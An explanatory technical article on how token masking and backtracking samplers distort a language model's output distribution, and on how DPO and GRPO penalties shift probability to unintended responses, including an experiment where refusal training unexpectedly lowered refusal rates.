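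The effect can be much larger in real use. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a programmer who wants to compute the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The function the model is most likely to write, matrix_rank, no longer exists in that version. The next most likely, linalg.matrix_rank, does exist and has a probability of 19.21%. But masking allows the model to start with "matrix", since other functions also begin that way, and the model does so 60.46% of the time. The mask blocks "rank" only after the model has written "matrix_", when "rank" has 99.59% of the probability. The model then usually completes the name as matrix_power, which does something else. Masking raises the probability of matrix_power from 0.20% to 57.70%.

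### The exact correction and its cost

To get the right proportions, the sampler needs to know how likely each prefix is to lead to a permitted text. Call this probability h. For any prefix, h is the chance that the unedited model, continuing from there, finishes with a text that satisfies the rule. The chance that the model writes token x_t next and then satisfies the rule is the token's probability times h for the longer prefix. Dividing by the total over all tokens, which is h for the current prefix, gives the exact next-token distribution:

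$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},C)=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;h(x_{\le t})}{h(x_{<t})}$$

Sampling should weight each token's probability by the chance that its continuation stays valid. Masking treats this chance as 1 whenever it is above zero.

In the three-digit example, a string that starts with 0 satisfies the rule half of the time, and a string that starts with 1 does so a quarter of the time. The weights for the first digit are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for 0 and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for 1, so 0 should have probability 2/3 and 1 should have 1/3. After a 0, both digits have the same h, so the two allowed strings that start with 0 get 1/3 each.

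*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same correction and notes that it is intractable to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 ways to continue a text by 20 tokens, and the sampler would need h for every candidate token at every step. Sampling continuations gives an estimate, but the model would have to write many extra texts for each token of output.

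The exact distribution is a sensible target when the rule specifies a format, but it may be the wrong one when the developer just dislikes a word. Suppose half of a model's stories are about travel, four in five of those mention a hotel, and no other story does. If we discard all stories with hotels and rescale the rest, travel stories fall from half of the total to a sixth. If the topic is settled before the word comes up, masking "hotel" keeps travel stories at half, and the model writes about guesthouses instead. A developer who wants to remove a word but keep the topics would prefer masking, or backtracking over a short distance.

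### Cheaper approximations

*Rejection sampling* gives the exact distribution without computing h. The model writes a whole text without restrictions, and if the text breaks the rule, the sampler discards it and the model starts again. On average this takes 1/P(C) drafts. The 500-step ban takes 2.7 drafts, which may be acceptable. If the banned token were ten times as likely at each step, it would take about 24,000.

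*ASAp*, a 2024 method for grammar-aligned decoding, stores each forbidden text it generates and subtracts that text's probability from every prefix leading to it, so its estimates of h improve over time. Published descriptions differ on what it does after an error. Melcer and colleagues say it starts again, which keeps the output distribution exact, while Li and colleagues say it continues from the current prefix, so only later outputs benefit. This difference affects how well the method works when a user wants only a few outputs.

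Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise, *approximately aligned decoding*, which goes back only as far as necessary. After an error, it updates its probability estimates and checks the draft from the beginning. It keeps each token with a probability equal to the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one (or always, if the new one is higher). When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement and continues from there. Ruling out one more text usually changes the probabilities of early tokens very little, so the method keeps most of the draft. The output distribution is still not exact, because the sampler makes these checks only after an error.

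AdapTrack backtracks in a similar way, but it also uses information about all the forbidden next tokens at each step, whether or not the model sampled them. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55% once the sampler accounts for "rank" being unavailable. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" about 0.9% of the time and otherwise tries another beginning, such as the one that leads to linalg.matrix_rank.

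*Sequential Monte Carlo* writes several drafts in parallel. Each draft uses masking, but the sampler multiplies its weight by Z_t at every step, so a draft loses weight whenever the mask removes a lot of probability. At intervals, the sampler copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the three-digit example, 100 appears twice as often as each of the other strings but carries half the weight, so the two effects cancel. This cancellation is reliable only with many drafts. To get by with fewer, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the language model. For this simpler model they can compute h exactly, and they use the result to guide each draft. They also mask tokens that would leave too little room to finish within the length limit, a problem that ordinary masking ignores. (With 16 drafts, ordinary masking still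 left 4.6% of JSON outputs invalid.)

Özgü and colleagues estimate h with less computation. They have the language model write 1,000 texts without restrictions, label each one according to whether it satisfies the grammar, and train a small classifier to predict the label. The classifier's only inputs are the candidate token and the current states of the parser and the lexer, which splits the text into symbols for the parser. Masking software already tracks both states. During generation, their method, SHIM, adds the logarithm of the predicted probability of satisfying the grammar to each permitted token's logit.

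| Method | Cost | Result compared with plain masking |
|---|---|---|
| ASAp, tested by Özgü and colleagues | 16.6 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking | Further from the exact distribution on 11 of 14 grammars, with 100 samples per grammar |
| Approximately aligned decoding, tested by Melcer and colleagues | 1.21 model calls per output token, against 1.11 | KL divergence from the exact distribution of 0.15 instead of 0.38, in a toy task with a severe restriction |
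| AdapTrack, tested by Li and colleagues | Extra model calls whenever it backtracks | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B picked the right function in 49.3% of 1,000 real files, up from 35.6% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with a small hidden Markov model, tested by Dang and colleagues | 3.1 times as long per token as unrestricted generation, against 1.08 times for masking | 71.5% of function calls correct instead of 69.7%, with 16 drafts for each method |
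| SHIM with its simpler classifier, tested by Özgü and colleagues | 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking, plus training for each grammar | KL divergence about four times lower on average over the same 14 grammars |

These gains are hard to compare because the tasks differ so much. AdapTrack's most striking gain came on a test that Li and colleagues built around library functions that had moved to longer names, where masking should do worst. The method raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B from 11.0% to 50.6% on that test. On HumanEval, a general set of short programming problems, it raised Qwen2.5 Coder 7B from 64.2% to 69.2%. Özgü and colleagues measured how close the outputs were to the exact distribution but not whether they were more useful. The simpler classifier beat masking on three of the four database queries they tested.

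Another approach is to train the model to fit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates outputs under the grammar and rewards those to which the original model assigns high probability and which contain enough information to reconstruct the input. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, scores under greedy decoding rose by an average of 9.8 points. Generation takes no more computation than ordinary masking, but unlike the other methods, this one changes shared weights and so can have side effects.

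### When the distortion is small

A developer can bound the distortion without computing h. Masking never makes a permitted text less likely, so if it always leads to a complete text, the total variation between the masked distribution and the exact one can't exceed 1 − P(C), the share of the unedited model's outputs that break the rule. If the unedited model uses a word in 1% of its outputs, masking that word gives a distribution within 0.01 of the exact one. For the PyTorch function the limit is about 0.6, so the distortion could be much larger.

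The distortion can also be small when the rule affects many outputs. If the banned token has the same probability at every step regardless of the preceding text, as in the 500-step ban, then h is the same for every permitted token at a given step, and masking is exact. The distortion is large only when some permitted tokens are much more likely than others to lead to text that breaks the rule.

The difference between the exact and masked distributions varies in size. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, the KL divergence between them was 0.52 on one grammar and 0.006 on another. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.006 means the total variation distance is at most about 0.055.

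What a rule forbids may matter more than how the sampler enforces it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested masking that prevents type errors in TypeScript code. The masking mostly made the programs worse. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without masking and 72.3% with it.

Much of the loss came from the checker behind the mask, which rejected some correct programs. For example, it couldn't handle calls to functions defined later in the program. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without restrictions. In one case, the model was about to call isPalindrome before defining it. As with "cat", the checker allowed the beginning of the word, "is", and then blocked the rest, so the model wrote isNaN, an existing function that tests for something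 else.

At low temperature, Biagiola and colleagues found no significant difference on about three-quarters of the problems between the likelihoods the model assigned to solutions generated with the mask and without it. They compared only ten solutions of each kind per problem, so they could have missed moderate differences. Where Gemma-2-2B solved a problem both ways, the likelihoods were almost identical, but these may be problems where the mask had little effect.

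They then switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which a checker can cover the whole language. With a complete checker, masking improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed parts of the language from the checker, correctness fell by up to 97%. For someone writing a list of banned words, this suggests first checking what legitimate text the list would block, because a better sampler can't produce a right answer that the list forbids.

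### The Antislop sampler

Paech and colleagues designed their sampler to remove "slop", their term for words and phrases that language models overuse. It backtracks over a short distance and makes no attempt to estimate h. It works as follows:

1. The model writes text as usual, and the sampler saves the next-token probabilities at every step.
2. The sampler compares the text with a list of words, phrases and regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match a whole family of sentences, such as "It's not X, it's Y".
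3. When a complete match appears, the sampler deletes the text back to the first token of the match.
4. It lowers the saved probability of that token and draws again, ignoring tokens that are much less likely than the top candidate.
5. If the draw produces the same token again, the sampler lets the phrase stand at that position, because it could otherwise loop forever.

The sampler acts only once the entire phrase has appeared, so a ban on "catatonic" still allows "cat". It also checks word boundaries, so a ban on the word "cat" doesn't affect "cation".

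The reduction in step 4 depends on a setting s between 0 and 1, called the ban strength:

$$p_{new}=p_{old}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

This is the same as lowering the token's logit by about 23s. At s = 1, the probability shrinks by a factor of ten billion, which in practice bans the token. Lower values of s give a *soft ban*, which allows the phrase when there is no good alternative.

Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model starts with "The art of", and the most likely next token is "Tapestry", with a probability of 0.99, followed by "Mural", with 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the sampler multiplies 0.99 by 10^(−2) and gets 0.0099, so "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry". If the sampler ignores tokens with less than 10% of the top candidate's probability, "Tapestry" is the only one left, so the model writes it and the essay stays on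 topic. With s = 0.4, the reduced probability would be 0.000099, and "Mural" would be about five times as likely as "Tapestry". A soft ban needs some tuning because the right strength depends on how certain the model is in the places where the word belongs.

Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for short stories that had to include a listed phrase exactly three times. At s = 0.4, the sampler fully allowed the phrases in these stories and still removed 90% of them from ordinary writing.

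### Testing the sampler against token bans

The main experiments used gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google. To find its overused phrases, Paech and colleagues had it write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit and compared its word frequencies with those in human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in the model's stories as in the human writing. The researchers then made lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns from the most overused words, word pairs and word triples.

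They then generated 1,000 stories under each condition, from prompts they had not used for training. They measured how much less often the listed patterns appeared and how varied the vocabulary was, and had GPT-5 grade each story for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. The unedited model scored 67.8 out of 100. They also tested the models they had retrained to avoid the patterns on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and writing very long stories, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged. Some of the retraining experiments also used Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B.

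The sampler removed all of the listed patterns, and its output scored slightly higher for quality than the unedited model's. Paech and colleagues also tried banning tokens with a logit bias of −100. With 8,000 patterns, the quality score fell to 28, and the stories were full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. Paech and colleagues consider token bans unusable even at 2,000 patterns. A smaller test with 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results.

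The experiment shows that first-token bans can't handle long lists of phrases. Banning the first token of "voice barely above a whisper" would remove the word "voice" from every story, and doing the same for thousands of phrases would remove much of ordinary English. The failure comes from the method, since the sampler handled the same lists. The token bans' low score is little evidence of how well banning a short list of carefully chosen tokens would work.

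The sampler removes the patterns by design, so full suppression mainly confirms that the software works. No human readers graded the stories, and GPT-5's grades might not reflect the replacement of one cliché with another. Paech and colleagues anticipate this problem in their published configuration file, where a comment describes further rounds to catch slop that emerges after the first set is gone. Their tests also covered only creative writing, where a good alternative nearly always exists, while a legal clause or a drug name can be rephrased in fewer ways.

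The sampler's main drawback is that it is slow. A long list can force it to backtrack hundreds of times in one text, and each time the model has to rewrite the passage. With a list of 1,000 patterns, throughput fell by 69%, so the same text took about 3 times as long. With 8,000 patterns, it fell by 96%, and the text took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few applications need such long lists. Part of the delay also comes from their implementation, which generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete. To avoid the delay, they use the sampler's replacements as training data for final token preference optimization, a method that builds the same preferences into the model's weights.

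## Where the probability goes when preference training penalises a response

Banning a token shares its probability among the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities they already had, but penalising a response in training may not. The developer specifies which response should become less likely, while the training method and the model's existing weights determine what replaces it. The replacement may be the response the developer wanted, a harmless variant, or something worse.

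People or another model make the judgements used in preference training. The older approach trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model, so it is simpler and takes less compute.

### What the DPO loss controls

A *loss* is a number that training tries to reduce. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

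$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{ref}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (usually a copy from before DPO), β is a positive constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The only part of the formula that training can change is the ratio of the two probabilities, or equivalently the difference between their logarithms.

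Suppose the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one with 0.01, a ratio of 20 to 1. Training could raise the ratio to 100 to 1 by moving the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.008, or by lowering both, to 0.10 and 0.001. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.616 in both cases, but in the second, more than half of the pair's original probability moves to other responses.

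In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. The loss can't distinguish these cases because it has terms only for the preferred and dispreferred responses.

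### The squeezing effect

To see what a penalty does at a single step, take the softmax formula and ask how the log-probability of a rejected token r depends on each logit:

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_r}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}1-p_r & \text{if } i=r\\ -p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training lowers ln p_r by moving the logits a small distance against this gradient. With step size η, the rejected token's logit falls by η(1 − p_r), and every other token's logit rises by ηp_i. The logit of a token with probability 0.70 therefore rises 3.5 times as much as that of a token with probability 0.20.

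This example uses "Billy woke up in a" again, now with four possible next words and new invented probabilities. The step size is 1, much larger than in real training, so that the effect is easy to see.

| | Original | "spaceship" banned | "spaceship" penalised | "bed" penalised | "spaceship" penalised and "tent" raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 0.70 | 0.707 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| tent | 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
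| hotel | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| spaceship | 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In the third column, the penalty multiplies the exponential of the logit by e^0.70 ≈ 2.01 for "bed" but only by e^0.20 ≈ 1.22 for "tent". After renormalisation, "tent" falls from 0.20 to 0.139, even though the penalty targeted only "spaceship". "Bed" gains about thirteen times as much probability as "spaceship" loses. If "tent" is the preferred word, the DPO loss still falls, because the ratio of "tent" to "spaceship" rises from 20 to about 66.

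Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the rejected option always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other options always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. For a very small step, an unpenalised token gains only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_r$$

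When "spaceship" is the rejected word, the right-hand side is about 0.53, so only "bed" gains. The right-hand side is negative when "bed" is rejected, so every other word gains (fourth column). The damage is therefore worst when training penalises something the model was already unlikely to write and one alternative is much more likely than the others.

The effect of a penalty therefore depends on where the rejected responses come from. *Off-policy* training takes both responses from a fixed dataset, often written by people or other models, so the model may assign them very low probability. *On-policy* training uses responses that the model has just generated. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats penalties as a normal part of preference learning and weakens them only when a rejected response is already very improbable. Lowering the probability of such a response further teaches the model little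 and can still move a lot of probability elsewhere.

### Raising the preferred word as well

DPO also trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response. If "tent" and "spaceship" are alternatives at the same prefix, the two gradients' effects on the logits of "bed" and "hotel" cancel. The logit of "tent" rises by η, the logit of "spaceship" falls by η, and the others do not change. In the last column of the table, the probability of "tent" doubles, while the probabilities of "bed" and "hotel" stay in the same ratio.

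Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but note that it requires identical contexts. Suppose the preferred response is "tent beside a lake" and the rejected one is "spaceship near Mars". The cancellation applies to the first word, but after "spaceship", training penalises "near" at a prefix that does not occur in the preferred response, so no upward push opposes the squeezing there. Final token preference optimization avoids this problem by comparing alternatives at a single prefix. Negative preference optimization, an unlearning method, has no preferred response to raise.

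A badly placed penalty can also affect other contexts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) first derives the squeezing for the training input, then shows how the disturbance can spread to predictions on other inputs.

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random strings of words. During DPO, almost all of these eventually became less likely.

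To find the missing probability, they then recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position in each preferred response. The sum over each response rose on average from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the training data. The models had become more certain of their top choices, as the squeezing effect predicts. The fall in probability was also faster in models that had had more supervised fine-tuning beforehand, which had already made their distributions more concentrated.

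These measurements are teacher-forced. A whole response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability below 10^(−56), so lowering that probability further frees a negligible amount for other responses. The important change happens at individual steps, where the most likely token can take probability from reasonable alternatives and make the text more repetitive.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the later penalty would fall on responses to which the model gave a high probability. They had Qwen1.5-1.8B answer 1,000 test questions with and without this extra training, and used two other models to pick the better answers.

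| DPO epochs | Wins for the modified training, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The preparation made answers slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The judges disagreed about the size of the benefit, and a 51.5% win rate over about 1,000 comparisons is within sampling error of no difference. The comparison also left out answers that degenerated into repetition. Ren and Sutherland report that these were less common with the preparation, so leaving them out may understate its advantage.

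### When "No" beats "Never" and "Yes" wins

Razin and colleagues simplified the problem until most of the usual explanations no longer applied. Their prompts asked whether the model would make a certain statement, such as that the ends justify the means, and each answer was a single token. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on 1,000 such prompts with suitable one-word answers. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of answers, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

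| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
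| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The size of the fall in a response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. In one test, Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but the notable gains went to tokens such as "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front, a change a user would hardly notice. When the two responses in a training pair had similar meanings, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. A developer who trained a model to prefer a polite refusal to a blunt one could therefore get a model that agrees to the request.

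These are next-token probabilities at one prefix, so a changed prefix can't explain them. They show the largest fall between any two training steps, not always the first and last, averaged over the runs in which the loss fell steadily. Displacement was less severe without the initial fine-tuning. "No" in OLMo-1B then fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and the token that gained notably was another form of "No". Displacement still occurred in all six combinations of model and pair, but tokens with the opposite meaning were much less common among those that gained probability.

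The squeezing effect doesn't explain these results on its own, since both tokens were alternatives at the same prefix. Razin and colleagues prove that if training could change only the last layer, the preferred token would never become less likely in this setting, so the explanation has to involve earlier layers.

For each prefix, those layers produce a *hidden embedding* h, a long list of numbers that summarises the prefix. Every token i in the vocabulary has its own list W_i, called its *unembedding*. The token's logit is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. DPO moves h in the direction W_(y⁺) − W_(y⁻), so a token's logit changes in proportion to

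$$\langle W_i,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

A toy example with two numbers per token shows how "Yes" can gain. The first number represents negation and the second emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1), away from both negation and emphasis. If h moves by half of this, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, while the logits of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2.

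| | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.529 |
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.460 |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But "Never" has more negation than "No" in this example, so the easiest way to move h away from it is towards "Yes". If the rejected token had been "Yes", the same calculation would have moved h towards negation and raised the probability of "No".

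Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. Whether "No" gains or loses probability overall depends on which effect is larger. In the real models, Razin and colleagues found that most of the difference between the two unembeddings pointed in directions unrelated to the preferred token, so tokens with other meanings could gain substantial probability.

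### Similar responses and the CHES score

The same reasoning extends to whole responses. Let g⁺ be the gradient of ln π_θ(y⁺ | x) with respect to all the model's weights, and g⁻ the gradient for the rejected response. Applying the chain rule to a small DPO step gives

$$\Delta\ln\pi(y^+)\propto\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle,\qquad \Delta\ln\pi(y^-)\propto\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2$$

The inner product of g⁺ and g⁻, the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses, measures how much the weight changes that raise one response's probability also raise the other's. If it is larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖², training lowers the probability of both responses. This is called *gradient entanglement*, and it affects every loss that depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

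A small training step lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response when the inner product of their gradients is greater than the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. This is better understood as the general condition that the other explanations try to explain, although it is sometimes presented as a rival to them. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so both responses can fall only if the rejected one has the longer gradient. Very unlikely tokens tend to have long gradients, and a long response has more tokens to contribute. The risky pairs are those in which the rejected response is improbable or long and its gradient points in much the same direction as the preferred one's.

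Calculating the gradients for every training pair would be expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper approximation, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* or CHES score:

$$CHES_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

The symbol h with a subscript is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of a response. The score adds up these embeddings for each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A higher score indicates that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts more displacement. Computing the score requires running the model over the dataset once, without training.

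To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general instructions, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probabilities of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls. Razin and colleagues found similar results on a second dataset and with IPO, another loss based on the same gap.

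The score depends partly on response length. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected response usually raise the score. The later experiments used a normalised version to avoid selecting pairs by length. It divides the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the preferred response's length.

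Preference pairs can also interfere with each other through shared weights. Suppose one pair trains the model to prefer "Yes" over "No", while the preferred answer to another prompt is "Sure". If the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the second prompt too, training on the first pair can move probability there from "Sure" to "Yes". This happens only if the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, as they did for all the prompts that Razin and colleagues checked from the one-word tests. A developer who inspects each pair separately could miss this.

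### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could change what models write. They tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

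After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The judge scored freely generated responses of up to 512 tokens, so these figures reflect the responses users would have received, not just the first word.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the data taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. This resembled teaching it to prefer "No" to "Never". Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest CHES scores. Training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the data.

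The experiment tested three changes to the training:

- Adding a supervised term, −λ ln π_θ(y⁺ | x), which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, prevented the fall in refusals.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores raised refusals by more than the supervised term did.
- Replacing the data with pairs of one human-labelled refusal and one non-refusal, written by a range of models, also avoided both displacement and the fall in refusals.

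The supervised term adds a multiple of ‖g⁺‖² to the change in the preferred response's log-probability, which can outweigh the entanglement. This protects the preferred response, but penalising the rejected one still changes other probabilities. Using pairs of clearly different responses addresses the cause more directly.

The filtered dataset had only about 18 pairs, though (5% of 370), fewer than the 32 in a normal training batch. Less training would limit the damage even if the pairs were chosen at random, so the comparison may exaggerate the value of the score. Less training wouldn't explain why refusals increased, however. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

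Developers have used DPO successfully on many models, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common. Their refusal test used small models from 2024, relatively few prompts, and data in which most pairs did little to teach the model to distinguish refusing from complying. The test is still a convincing warning about that kind of data, and developers can easily produce it when they use a model's own responses to strengthen something the model already does well.

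### When a falling likelihood is harmless

A fall in the preferred responses' likelihood doesn't always need a special cause. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an earlier argument based on KL divergence. If the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{ref}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right]=-KL(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

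Any change to the model, even a good one, therefore makes the reference model's typical output less likely on average. This is relevant to DPO because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. Displacement still isn't inevitable, because preferred responses in a real dataset need not resemble samples from the reference model. In Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. The argument also doesn't predict where the probability goes, so it can't explain why "Yes" becomes more likely than "No".

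Another argument, usually called *likelihood over-optimisation*, is that making preferred responses more likely doesn't necessarily improve a model's output, and can make it worse if taken too far. Some of Ren and Sutherland's results support the first, weaker part of this claim. After four epochs of ordinary DPO, the model's answers beat its pre-DPO answers in 67% or 64% of comparisons, depending on the judge, even though the likelihood of the preferred responses had been falling. Most of this improvement came after the likelihood began to fall. With Ren and Sutherland's modified training, four epochs also produced better answers than six.

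A sharp fall in the likelihood of the preferred response is still a useful warning. When it happens, the developer should check which tokens gained probability and sample some complete responses. The developer needs to act if the model has become more likely to comply with unsafe requests, but not if the probability has only moved to variants of "Yes".

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Since 2025, much of the work on penalties has moved to reinforcement learning for reasoning. A widely used method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a share s of the group is correct, then the weights on the answers are

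$$A_{correct}=\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}},\qquad A_{wrong}=-\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

If six of eight answers to a question are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The method therefore penalises a mistake most heavily on questions that the model usually gets right. Every token in an answer receives the same weight, so the method penalises the correct steps in a wrong answer as much as the error.

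Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalising incorrect answers affects the probability of correct ones. For each maths question, they started from the original weights, made a single GRPO update and compared the log-probabilities of the model's correct answers before and after. Some barely increased, and others fell. When the researchers removed the penalties and trained only on the correct answers, the log-probabilities usually increased much more.

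The worst cases often involved wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. A wrong answer listed all the primes but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted 8 odd primes instead of 9. The penalty also covered the correct reasoning, including words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" that the correct answers needed.

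Deng and colleagues propose a correction called NTHR. For each token in a wrong answer, it estimates how much penalising that token would lower the probability of the group's correct answers. The estimate is based on how similar the token's hidden embedding and prediction error are to those of tokens in the correct answers. NTHR then reduces or removes the penalty on the tokens with the largest estimated effect. The table gives average scores for generated answers on five maths benchmarks.

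| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | Without penalties | With NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 39.84 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.10 | 37.80 | Not reported | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | Not reported | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | Not reported | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | Not reported | 36.30 |

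The first row shows that penalties can help. In the single-update test, removing them usually raised the likelihood of correct answers more than keeping them did, but after full training it lowered the average benchmark score by 1.3 points. That difference is small, and about half of it comes from a single question on the 30-question AIME 2024. NTHR's advantage is more consistent, appearing in all five rows, but it also depends on few questions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the whole gain comes from five more correct answers on the 40-question AMC test.

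The squeezing calculation suggests why penalties might help when a model often makes the same mistake. The penalty then applies to a likely continuation, as in the table column where "bed" was the target. All the alternatives become more likely, including any correct ones. When the penalised token is rare, the penalty instead raises the probability of the token that was already most likely.

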